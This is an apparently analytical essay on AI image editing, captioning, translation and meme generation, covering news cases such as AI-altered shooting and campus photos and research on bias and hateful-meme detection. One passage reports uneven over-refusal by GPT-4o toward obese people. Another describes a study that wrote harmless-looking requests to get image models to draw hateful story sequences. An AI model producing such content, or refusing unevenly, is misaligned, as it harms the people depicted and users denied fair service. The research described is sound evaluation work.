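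*Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) describes an AI-enhanced version of a blurry video frame in which Pretti appears to hold something like a handgun. Videos from several angles show a phone. A small dark object in a blurred hand could be either. If the model filled in what people usually hold in pictures of struggles with armed officers, a gun would have been a likely result, though nobody has traced how the model produced the image.

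Raymond Thomas, a retired American general, shared the picture without a caption in response to statements by two senior officials, and other users took it as proof that Pretti was armed. Days later, Senator Dick Durbin shared a video of himself condemning the killing on the Senate floor and displaying the AI-enhanced image. Viewers could see an armed threat or a helpless victim in the same image, depending on whether they looked at Pretti's hand or at the gun pointed at his head.

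The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) compared the picture with the original frame in an alternating animation, and Briceño found a hidden Google watermark in the edited picture. Users on X demanded an apology from Durbin. His office told the news agency AFP that staff hadn't realised the image was "slightly edited" (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026). "Slightly" understates the editing, since a kneeling officer in the picture has no head and his rifle sinks into the ground.

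Somebody also ran Pretti's staff portrait, a poor-quality photo of a photo, through an AI model to make it clearer. The edited version showed him with broader shoulders, a deeper tan and a less prominent nose. The news channel MS NOW broadcast the edited version, and critics including the podcaster Joe Rogan accused the channel of making Pretti more handsome. MS NOW replied that it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing about the edit. We Got This Covered reports that the channel later replaced the segment on YouTube and added an editor's note.

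The portrait gave some viewers a false impression of Pretti's looks. Others noticed the edit but wrongly concluded that MS NOW had made it.

### "The observation holds"

On election night in November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for *The Free Press*, attended a party for the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, who won his Senate race. On X, she posted a picture of a woman's shoes and handbag and listed the designer brands she had seen. Landymore (2026), in *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters*, reads the post as an attempt to make El-Sayed's supporters look rich and out of touch.

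Viewers soon noticed that the picture was suspiciously glossy. Some ran it through detectors, which found watermark data from an OpenAI model. *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag didn't match any style Chanel had sold and that the shoe straps had several holes that aren't in the real Valentino design.

Reingold then admitted that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the photo, but she insisted that the woman was real and was wearing those items. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* quotes her statement that "the observation holds."

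She may well be right about the brands. If so, the picture was misleading only about how the shoes and bag looked, which is much less serious than turning a phone into a gun.

However, she posted the picture to support her claim about the brands, and the edited version can't do that. Suppose the original showed a quilted bag with a blurred clasp. A model might well draw a Chanel clasp, because pictures of quilted bags so often show one. The sharpened picture would then look like proof of a Chanel bag whether or not the woman owned one. Reingold's own testimony or the unedited photo could support her claim, but the details ChatGPT added are only guesses.

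### The student missing from the banner

In September 2026, a friend sent the Stanford student Billy Ramirez two pictures. One was a photo of him with two other students at a Lunar New Year dinner in 2024. The other, from a banner in a student housing centre, had a Black woman in his place. Xu (2026) reports in *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy* that Stanford's housing and dining department had used generative AI to make the banner. The software had also slimmed the other two students' faces and put Stanford merchandise on the group.

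Anyone passing the banner would have believed that this woman, who doesn't exist, had eaten with the other two students. They might also have got a false impression of how diverse the university is. Stanford's class of 2029 was 5.8% Black, down from 7% for the class before it, and Ramirez complained that the university wanted to look diverse without doing the work.

Ramirez, who is Hispanic, pointed out the edit in a post on Fizz, a social media app for students. The university confirmed the edit, said that it broke a rule against using AI to alter images of Stanford people, and removed the banners. It also promised a review, according to KQED's *Stanford AI Usage, ‘Face Swaps’ on Campus Banner Sparks National Backlash*. The university already had the unaltered photo and had used it before.

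It is less clear whether the staff meant to replace him. The picture alone can't show whether they requested a different student or requested only Stanford sweatshirts and failed to check the faces. Molloy (2026), in *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising*, nonetheless takes it as evidence of the university's racial preferences and supposes that staff expected nobody to notice.

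Replacing a man with a woman of another race is a much bigger change than the lighter skin that Seo and colleagues usually found, so it is less likely to be an accident. Even an accident would be a serious failure of checking, because the other two people in the photo remained and anyone with the original could see that the third had been replaced.

### What viewers notice and believe

Emily Vraga, a health communication researcher, told Michigan Public (2024) that many studies show people find it very hard to tell which online images are real, and that this was true even before ChatGPT. The cases here are consistent with her view. Durbin's staff didn't notice that an officer in the image had no head, perhaps because they were looking at the gun pointed at Pretti's head.

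News stories can't show how often viewers catch such edits, though, since an edit that fools everybody never becomes a story. They do suggest that it helps to have something to compare the picture with, which most people who see it in a feed don't have. Ramirez's friend had the original photo, *Vanity Fair*'s writers knew the products, and the fact-checkers had other videos of the shooting.

Software that looks for watermarks helps only some of the time. Google's Gemini recognised the Pretti picture because a Google tool had made or edited it. But when Gizmodo showed Gemini one of the fake pictures of Good's killer, made with another company's tool, it called the image "likely a real photograph".

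Looking for the usual signs of AI can also mislead people. In July 2026, Senator Mitch McConnell's office released a photo that included a newspaper, and a close-up of the paper full of garbled letters then spread online. Garbled text is a well-known sign of AI, so the close-up led people to believe the photo was fake. Thompson (2026) explains in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* that an AI tool had generated the garbled letters in the close-up. In the real photo, the print is blurry, and the layout matches that day's *Washington Post* sports section.

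A correction may also fail to change how people feel about the person in the photo. Michigan Public describes one study in which fact checks changed how Australians felt about their politicians, and another in which fact checks of Trump changed what Americans believed about particular facts but not their views of him. Both studies tested fact checks of politicians rather than edited photos, so they are only a rough guide. But someone who saw the edited photo of Pretti with a gun might accept that he was holding a phone and still think of him as dangerous.

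### Retouching before AI

Photographers have long retouched their pictures by darkening skies, cropping out bystanders and removing dust, and a modern phone sharpens a photo before its owner sees it. If these edits are acceptable, the objection to Reingold's picture may seem to be only a dislike of a new tool.

The A.V. Club replies that many ways of editing a picture don't add new information to it. Traditional sharpening is a good example. It moves each pixel value $v$ further away from the average $m$ of its neighbours:

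$$v' = v + k\,(v - m)$$

A row of pixels across the edge of a strap might have the values 100, 100, 100, 140, 140, 140. With $k$ set at 0.5, the third pixel drops to 90 and the fourth rises to 150, because the neighbours of each average 120. The step at the edge grows from 40 to 60, which makes it look crisper. The other values stay the same. The method can exaggerate grain and leave a faint halo along an edge, but it can't add a hole to a plain strap.

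A person using older tools also usually knows what they have changed. A retoucher who painted extra holes into a shoe strap would know they were false. Reingold asked for a sharper picture and may not have noticed the holes until *Vanity Fair* did, and even an honest editor can't disclose a change they haven't noticed.

People faked photographs before AI, but they got into trouble for it, and the long history of such pictures doesn't make them any more honest. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Race on Campus*, the university apologised more than 20 years ago for adding a Black student's face to a picture of a football crowd on an admissions brochure. This looks very similar to the Stanford case.

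The defence works better for pictures that nobody expects to be a factual record. WKAR's (2024) report on sports photography contrasts photojournalists, who should show events truthfully, with designers for teams and brands, who face few limits on altering images. People who expect a poster to exaggerate will seldom believe every detail. Stanford's banner was also advertising, but it presented real students at a real dinner, and viewers had no reason to think one of them was invented.

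Minor sharpening of a news photo is harder to judge. When the technology site GeekWire debated whether to publish an AI-enhanced photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an AI expert called it a grey area and suggested telling readers that the photo was "sharpened by AI". Such a note is better than none, but many readers will misunderstand it in the same way Reingold misunderstood. They will take "sharpened" to mean that the edges are crisper, and won't suspect that the software may have redrawn the face.

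## Captions, summaries and translations that insult or misstate

A model that captions a photo, summarises an article or translates a letter leaves the original unchanged and produces text to use in its place. The people who rely on that text often can't easily check it. Someone who needs a Polish letter translated can't read Polish, a blind user can't see the photo, and people read summaries to avoid reading the whole article.

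A caption, summary or translation can give a *false description*, which states something that isn't true of the source, or a *demeaning description*, which mentions things that lower the person in other people's eyes, even if every word is true. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) define demeaning as casting social groups as lower in status and less deserving of respect.

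Suppose a photo shows a heavy woman piping icing onto a wedding cake.

| | Respectful | Demeaning |
|---|---|---|
| True | "A woman pipes icing onto a wedding cake." | "An overweight woman bends over a cake." |
| False | "A woman cuts a slice of wedding cake." | "An overweight woman sneaks a taste of the cake." |

Anyone who can see the photo can spot the two false captions. "An overweight woman bends over a cake" is accurate, so checking it against the photo won't reveal its fault, which is that it mentions her weight and leaves out her work. One way to test for this is to imagine a slim woman in her place. If the system would then have mentioned the icing and not her body, her size determined what the caption included.

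The caption "A lonely woman ices a cake" is harder to classify, since the woman may well be lonely. It makes sense to count this as a false description too, because the caption presents her loneliness as visible when the photo doesn't show it.

### Four public failures

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, found that Google's new Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under the label "Gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that a Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied about two hours after Alciné complained on Twitter. According to the AI Incident Database, Google's first fix failed, so the company stopped using the label. A New York Times report carried by Gadgets 360 (2015) described the removal as temporary. But AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still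 push racist tropes* cites *Wired*'s later finding that Google still withheld the label, even from photos of gorillas.

Blocking the word "gorilla" prevented that one insult and inconvenienced only the few people who search their photos for gorillas. It couldn't make the software better at recognising dark-skinned faces, which Zunger listed among the longer-term fixes. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch found that a Google image-labelling service had labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun".

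A Facebook mistranslation led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian worker in October 2017. He had posted a photo with a greeting that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a *Haaretz* article quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that the police thought he was planning an attack. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, though one could have caught the mistake in seconds. Facebook apologised and said it had taken steps to address the error.

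In October 2023, an Instagram user's profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". The technology news site 404 Media reports that the "See translation" button produced "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." The Arabic phrase alone produced "Thank God", so the word or the flag must have contributed to the error. Perhaps the system had learned to associate them with news about fighting. Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and fixed the problem quickly, but six days later it still hadn't explained the cause, 404 Media found.

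In December 2024, Apple's summary feature for phones condensed three BBC News alerts into one notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to 9to5Mac, a news site that covers Apple. Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. Users could tap the notification to read the original alerts, but the false claim appeared under the BBC's name and looked like a headline that needed no checking. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

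Apple did not suspend AI summaries for news and entertainment apps until January 2025, after more errors had come to light. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* lists a notification that named Luke Littler world darts champion before he had played the final, and another that falsely said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. For other apps, Apple put summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen, as The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* explains. The italics show that software wrote a summary, but not whether it is wrong.

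All four outputs were false, which probably helped them become news, because a single screenshot is enough to prove a headline false. A true but demeaning caption is easy to defend on its own, and the bias may show only when someone compares it with captions of other people.

### What early caption studies found

In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) compared how often captions mention the race of Black and white people. They took photos from COCO, a widely used collection with five human-written captions per photo, and had workers record the skin colour and apparent gender of 28,315 people in them. The human captions used racial terms for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white. Each mention may have been accurate, but mentioning race 18 times as often for people who appeared Black treats white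 as the normal case that needs no comment.

Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning models on COCO and tested them on 876 photos, matched so that the scenes were similar and mainly the people's skin colour differed. They used a classifier to predict from each caption's wording whether the person had lighter or darker skin. Its score is the chance that, given one random caption from each group, it correctly identifies which is which, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 62% on human captions and 63–68% on the models' captions.

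The human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so most of the models can't be clearly distinguished from people. Some of the differences were also harmless, such as a preference for "road" over "street". When the classifier used a measure of the captions' overall meaning, it scored 69% on human captions and only 52–56% on the models' blander captions.

One of the newer models, however, added racial or cultural terms to 14 captions, and for 10 of those photos the human captions contained none. It called one group of people "indians" when the word didn't apply. These captions were few, but they were false descriptions that the model didn't copy from the human captions.

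Wang and colleagues (2022) showed how much such counts depend on the method. They searched 17,360 captions by VinVL, a leading system of the time, for demeaning words. Many words have several meanings, only some of them insulting. No captions contained a word whose meanings were all insulting, but 977 contained a word with at least one insulting meaning. Their best estimate, based on each word's most common meaning, was zero.

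The researchers also found that VinVL was less likely to mention a tie in the photo when the main person appeared to be a woman, even after they accounted for the size and position of objects. Checking captions against a word list would not catch this kind of omission.

### Changing only the person

Matched photos still differ in small ways, so newer studies create sets of images in which little changes except the person. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used 171,000 AI-generated pictures of people at work, grouped into sets that varied the person's race, gender or physical characteristics. Five open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote more than 57 million responses. Software gave each response a toxicity score $t$ from 0 to 1, and Howard and colleagues measured the gap within each set:

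$$\text{MaxToxicity} = \max_i t_i - \min_i t_i$$

If a model wrote equally mild text about everyone in a set, the gap would be 0. The gap can't be negative, so random variation alone makes it positive. If the scores of ten pictures varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.016, the average gap would be about 0.05. GPT-4o's average gaps for plain descriptions were 0.05–0.06, so they may be mostly due to chance.

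In the sets that varied race and physical characteristics, asking for five keywords about the person's characteristics produced gaps two to four times as large as asking for a description. Most responses were neutral, but the words that models used disproportionately often for heavy Latino people included "lazy" and "incompetent", and those for Black men included "jail". Asking for keywords about someone's character invites a judgement that the picture can't support, whereas a model can answer a request for a description by reporting what is visible.

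Most of the 2026 tests measure such judgements directly. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 real photos of people in six occupations and used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders. The clothes, pose and background were meant to stay the same. The researchers then showed the models pairs of versions and asked which person earned more, which was better educated and which they would feel safer approaching.

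The models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. They often ranked Black women lowest and white men highest on income. The average split between two groups on the income question was about 93 to 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 92 to 8 for GPT-5. These figures may overstate the preference, because when two pictures differ only in the face and the model has to choose, even a slight leaning can decide the answer every time.

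Image editors also make unrequested changes, which is a problem for a test that relies on one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the editor may have changed a person's expression or apparent age along with their race, although their main findings held up in several checks for this.

Chen and colleagues' design helps separate the effect of a face from that of its surroundings. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested models in *VisBias* on photos with varying surroundings. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini's salary guesses differed more by gender on the VisBias photos than on their own images. Some of what looked like a reaction to gender in the earlier test probably came from clothes and settings.

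Age and body type may influence how models judge people more than race and gender do. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) had six open models choose between 25 pairs of words, such as "competent" or "incompetent", for AI-generated people. For each pair, they calculated how often the models picked the favourable word for each group, took the standard deviation across groups, and averaged the results. The average was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender, out of a maximum of 0.5. With two groups, a standard deviation of 0.030 means a gap of 6 percentage points. The models judged heavy and elderly people less favourably.

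Those four figures compare different faces. Kolli and colleagues also changed one detail at a time on the same face. In those comparisons, clothing style had the largest effect, especially on whether the models called someone wealthy or poor.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested how mentioning disability in a request changes a model's description of the same picture. Fifteen models described 200 images, first without any mention of disability and then after being told that the person might have one of nine types of disability. In one example, a person working at a tidy desk was described as "seemingly withdrawn and tense" once the request mentioned mental health. The second description contained unsupported inferences in 37% of cases for Grok 4, 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4o's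 rate was only 3%, but it wholly or partly declined to describe the person 42% of the time.

Asking a model to describe someone "considering they may have" a disorder encourages speculation, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary requests. Outright stereotypes were rarer, at 10% or less for every model. The AI judge compared the two texts without seeing the picture, so it couldn't check whether the person really looked tense.

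*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of everyday web pictures, suggests a milder problem. It reports that AI-written captions used crime-related words nearly three times as often for men as for women. But such words were rare, some may have been text visible in the picture, and the audit rated the captions safe overall. Together, the studies suggest that current models have biased associations about people but express few of them in plain captions, though the risk grows when the user asks what someone is like.

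### Whether to describe people at all

Blind and low-vision people use image descriptions to learn what sighted people see at a glance, including other people's appearance. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision users of the photo-describing assistant Be My AI, reports that the assistant mentions gender, approximate age, hair and sometimes ethnicity, such as "East Asian", and that participants valued this detail. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people wanted to be told about race in some contexts.

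Leaving these details out can also mislead. A sighted reader notices immediately that a panel on women's health is made up of five men. The caption "five people at a table" omits the most newsworthy detail.

The argument against letting AI guess gender from a photo is that a photo shows how people look, which may differ from who they are. Three participants in the Be My AI study said the app had got somebody's gender wrong. Telling a blind man that his friend, a trans woman, is a man insults her. A correct guess can also do harm if it reveals that she is trans to someone she hasn't told.

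Wang and colleagues list as harms both imposing an identity on people without their consent and failing to recognise people or features associated with a social group. A service risks the first harm if it names race and the second if it never does. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and Levy, 2021) compares how Facebook decided which identity terms to allow in its automatic descriptions with how museums write descriptions by hand, and finds no easy solution. An automatic service has only the photo to work from, whereas a museum can research the sitter in a portrait.

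As a compromise, one participant in the Be My AI study suggested saying "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman". The listener learns what a sighted person sees and can draw their own conclusion. This wording still relies on a guess about her gender, though, and descriptions of visible features can be as slanted as labels. For example, a service that mentions skin colour only when the skin is dark repeats the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found in human captions. The service should mention skin colour for everyone or for no one, unless the user asks or the picture's subject makes it relevant.

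Models can also treat people unequally by refusing to answer. When Howard and colleagues asked for keywords about a person's characteristics, GPT-4o refused 4–6% of the time if the person was obese, about five times its rate for other body types. They suggest a filter against offensive text may be the cause. A blind user would get an answer less often about an obese friend than about a slim one.

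How much a description should say about a person's appearance depends on who will receive it. A blind woman who privately asks what her new colleague looks like wants to know what her sighted coworkers can already see, and a phrase such as "appears to be in his fifties" makes clear that the age is a guess. A caption on a public photo repeats the guess to everyone who reads it, possibly including the colleague, so there should be a better reason to mention his age or race. A service should not guess at sexual orientation or invisible disabilities in either case. A blind user loses nothing by this, because a sighted person couldn't see them in the photo either.

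## Memes and restyled pictures whose parts are harmless

A meme (a picture, usually with a short text over it, that people copy and adapt) can insult people without describing them, often by pairing a harmless caption with a harmless picture. "Love the way you smell today" is a friendly sentence and a photo of a skunk is inoffensive, but sending someone the two together implies that the person stinks. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce a test they built at Facebook AI of how well software can judge such combinations.

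### How a picture changes what a sentence means

Another of their examples puts "Look how many people love you" over a picture of a tumbleweed. The picture contradicts the words, so readers take them as a sarcastic insult. The same sentence over a picture of a crowd is a compliment. "Look how many people hate you" is reassuring over the tumbleweed, because nobody is there, but insulting over the crowd.

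| | Tumbleweed | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| "Look how many people love you" | Insult | Compliment |
| "Look how many people hate you" | Reassurance | Insult |

Suppose a filter gives each picture a score $a$ and each text a score $b$, and blocks a meme if the sum is above some limit $c$. To block both insults, it needs

$$a_{\text{weed}} + b_{\text{love}} > c \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{crowd}} + b_{\text{hate}} > c$$

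To let the two kind memes through, it needs

$$a_{\text{crowd}} + b_{\text{love}} \le c \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{weed}} + b_{\text{hate}} \le c$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four scores total more than $2c$, but adding the other two shows that they total $2c$ or less. This is a contradiction, so no filter of this kind can sort all four memes correctly, however well it scores each part. A filter would have to judge the picture and the text together to do that.

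A picture can also change a sentence's meaning without sarcasm. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a pair of memes from Facebook's collection that depend on the word "blast". The word means a good time over a picture of friends dancing at a concert, but an explosion over a picture of a man in traditional dress, which makes the second meme a racist joke. Viewers have to know the stereotype already, because it isn't in the word or the photo. A viewer who didn't know it would probably be puzzled.

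Because a meme's meaning depends on the pairing of picture and text, replacing one can also remove the insult. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system that identifies whether the picture or the text is the source of the hate and replaces only that part.

### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as an attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or immigration status. Attacks include dehumanising comparisons, claims that a group is inferior, calls to exclude it and mockery of hate crimes. Insulting an individual isn't hate speech unless the insult concerns one of these characteristics, so the skunk meme is mean but not hateful.

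The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and picked out the memes. Annotators rebuilt these memes using licensed stock photos, and other annotators rated the results. For each hateful meme, they then looked for harmless variants, one with the same text over a different picture and one with the same picture but different text. The finished collection has 10,000 memes.

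The variants penalise shortcuts, such as treating every meme that contains the word "black" as hateful. In the test portion, a fifth of the memes combine the text of a hateful meme with a different picture that makes it harmless. A program that reads only the text gives both versions the same answer, so it gets one wrong. If the hateful originals are all in the test portion too, such a program can't score above 80%.

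The text-only program that Kiela and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 62.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Their best program, which used both the text and the picture, scored 69.5%. Trained annotators scored 84.7%.

Two later studies report higher scores. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) tests GPT-4o and several smaller open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. *KID* (2026) presents a system that first writes out background knowledge about things in the picture, such as the fact that far-right groups often use a certain cartoon frog.

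| System | Preparation | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2020 | Trained on Hateful Memes | 69.5% | Kiela and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | None | 65.0% | *Robust Adaptation* |
| Qwen2-VL | Trained on memes about Covid-19 | 69.3% | *Robust Adaptation* |
| Qwen2-VL | Trained on Hateful Memes | 82.1% | *Robust Adaptation* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 70.4% | *KID* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shown a few examples | 85.3% | *KID* |
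| KID | Trained on Hateful Memes | 85.4% | *KID* |
| Trained annotators | Four hours of instruction | 84.7% | Kiela and colleagues |

The best systems now match the annotators, but mostly on memes like those they trained on. When Qwen2-VL was trained on Covid-19 memes instead, it did no better than the best program of 2020. A platform faces new memes every week, so its system would probably perform closer to that lower level.

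Gemini's 15-point gain from a few examples suggests that it could already interpret many of the memes and mainly needed to learn where Facebook draws the line. But examples raised the untrained Qwen2-VL's score by less than a point. People also disagree about where the line is. The annotators' agreement score was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so a program can't be expected to get much closer to 100%.

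Newer general models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) reports that, without special training, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.8% on the Covid-19 memes, GPT-5.5 69.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4%. GPT-4o scored 67.2% on the same collection in the earlier study, only 2.3 points below GPT-5.5, although the two teams may have worded their questions differently.

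### Jokes that only hint

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) separates overt harm, such as a slur, from covert harm that a reader has to work out. On English memes, GPT-5.2 caught 88.5% of the overtly harmful jokes and 49.7% of the covertly harmful ones, while Gemini 3 Pro caught 61.3% and 10.5%.

GPT-5.2 caught 87.9% of the covert jokes written as plain text, so hints alone don't usually prevent detection. The comparison is rough because the collections contain different jokes, but it fits the idea that combining a picture with words is the hard part.

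Gemini 3 Pro scored low partly because it flags memes less readily. The published totals imply that it flagged about 2% of the safe memes, while GPT-5.2 flagged about 14%. A model that flags more memes will catch more harmful jokes but also wrongly flag more harmless ones. Sharshar and colleagues' guideline is also broad. It counts a joke as harmful if it includes themes such as sex, religion or disability that could cause discomfort, so many people would have let some of the "missed" jokes pass.

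Models can also misjudge memes they have read correctly. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a study of hate in Arabic memes, finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed hateful memes because it classified veiled attacks as humour or satire, not because it misread the text or picture. The model also flagged rude jokes in dialect that the annotators didn't consider hateful.

### When a user asks for the joke

Recognising a harmful meme is a different task from declining to make one. The first systematic tests of meme-making used software that is now obsolete. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) reports that 14.56% of the images from the text-to-image models it tested were unsafe, and that 24% of attempts to make new variants of hateful memes succeeded.

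*From Meme to Threat* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave four small open models 39 known hateful memes, including an antisemitic caricature, and asked for hate speech, a joke or a slogan based on each. When the requests were plainly worded, the models refused to write hate speech 5–28% of the time and never refused to write a joke or a slogan. An automatic scorer rated about 40% of the hate-speech responses and about 10% of the jokes and slogans as toxic.

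Here an innocently worded request accompanies a hateful picture. The models seem to have responded to the word "hate" in the instruction and ignored the hate in the image, even though they could usually explain the memes' meaning when asked.

Both sets of figures are rough. Ma and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it began "I am sorry, but", so a model that explained why the request was harmful would have counted as complying. The toxicity scorer processes only text, so it could give a low score to a mild sentence that becomes vicious under a caricature. Ma and colleagues also left out commercial models because those often refused, so the results are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini.

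Tests that use ordinary pictures find much less harm. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) presents a system that writes funny captions for supplied pictures. Its average scores for seven kinds of offensive language, including insults and threats, added up to 0.023. But this scorer also rates the caption without the picture, so "Love the way you smell today" would presumably get a low score too.

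*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) describes a model that turns a supplied picture into a meme. In the paper's evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 3.3% of the memes as high-risk. The true share could be higher, since Gemini 2.5 Pro detected only about a third of the covertly harmful English memes in Sharshar and colleagues' test.

An instruction to be funny can also change who appears in a picture. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni had ChatGPT make images "funnier" across 150 prompts. The funnier versions showed more people who were old, heavy or visually impaired, and fewer from groups stereotyped by race or gender. One explanation is that the developer had trained the model to avoid racial and sexist jokes but paid less attention to jokes about weight and age. If the same bias affects edits of real photos, asking for a funnier team picture might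 make colleagues look heavier.

Several harmless pictures can also form a hateful story when people see them in order. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Neither picture shows a theft, but together they imply that he stole from the couple.

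Leng and colleagues tested five current image models on 55 hateful stories, in two languages and three drawing styles. The models produced a full set of pictures in 4,717 of 4,950 attempts. Each model conveyed the intended story in more than 80% of its finished sets, and GPT Image 2 did so in 99.0%. The researchers deliberately wrote the requests so that each looked ordinary on its own, so these figures show what a determined person could get rather than how often it happens.

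### What a change of style keeps and what it changes

A drawing style can combine with a picture much as a caption does. Style transfer redraws a picture in another style, such as a woodcut or a cartoon, while keeping its content. A cartoon made from a photo of a man falling off a bicycle still shows him falling off.

His fall may now look comic because round faces and soft colours set a lighter tone. It may also seem less serious, since people are used to cartoon characters getting up again. The picture looks like the work of an illustrator or studio that had nothing to do with it. A generative editor also redraws his expression, so even the content only roughly matches the original.

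In March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT, and users began turning their photos into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio. NDTV's *White House Sparks Outrage With Ghibli-Style Post Of Sobbing Criminal* reports that brands, influencers and politicians joined in. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture.

On 27 March, the White House posted a cartoon in the same style on X. The Daily Beast's *Trump Admin Posts Its Most Unhinged Meme Yet* describes a stout immigration officer handcuffing a crying woman in front of an American flag. The woman was Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, whom the United States had deported after a conviction for trafficking fentanyl. According to NDTV, ICE arrested her in Philadelphia for allegedly trying to re-enter the country. Whoever made the cartoon may have typed the same instruction that thousands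 of people used to restyle their wedding photos.

### Objections to the cartoon and defences of it

Critics objected that the White House was mocking a woman in custody. She hadn't agreed to the picture and had no comparable way to answer it. Defenders can call the picture satire, which has to be free to ridicule people who don't like it. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on AI and humour, warns that overly strict filters risk censoring legitimate satire.

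But unlike the imagined cartoon of a minister in a swimming pool he had closed, this one isn't a comment on what its target did. Nothing in it refers to fentanyl, so someone who didn't know the case would see only a woman crying as an officer handcuffs her. It is also unusual for a government to make a joke about somebody it has just arrested.

The defence that the cartoon is political speech is stronger. Governments publicise arrests, voters disagree about deportation, and a platform that removed such posts would be taking sides. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) places the cartoon in a series of jokes about an immigration crackdown that faced lawsuits and warnings about inhumane conditions. This political context is a good reason to be wary of banning the cartoon, even though it is unkind.

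Common Dreams reports that in July 2025 the White House posted a congressman's official photo, altered to make him appear to cry. When people criticised the false tears in the photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, a White House official defended it in the same way as the Ghibli drawing, replying that "the memes will continue." But the arrest photo, unlike the drawing, could pass for a record of the event, and calling it a meme doesn't correct the false impression it gave viewers.

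Another objection is that the gentle style softens cruelty, so people who would hesitate to share a photo of a sobbing prisoner may share a cartoon of one. That is plausible, but many viewers would have read an identical cartoon as sympathetic if Basora-Gonzalez's family had posted it with a plea for her release. The mockery therefore depends partly on who posts the picture and what they write beside it, information an image editor doesn't have when it draws the picture.

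Artists object for a separate reason, which also applies to the wedding photos. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* notes that developers often collect creative work without the creators' consent, and raises the idea of a "right to style". The usual defence is that nobody owns a style. Illustrators have always learned by imitating one another, and a rule against copying large eyes and painted skies would restrict many of them.

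This answers the complaint that the pictures look like Ghibli's, but not the complaint about how the model learned to make them. Someone can think that anyone may use a style and still think a company should ask before it trains on a studio's films. It also doesn't resolve the problem of association. While a family portrait in Ghibli's style doesn't link the studio to any position, a government's deportation cartoon ties the studio's look to a policy it had no part in.

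### "Add a funny caption" to three photographs

Suppose three users type "add a funny caption". One uploads a photo of his own cat, one a photo of a classmate and one a photo of a massacre. The instruction is the same, so a system has to use the pictures or other information to treat the requests differently.

The cat photo is an easy case because the cat can't feel humiliated, the user wants a laugh, and the model needs no information beyond the photo.

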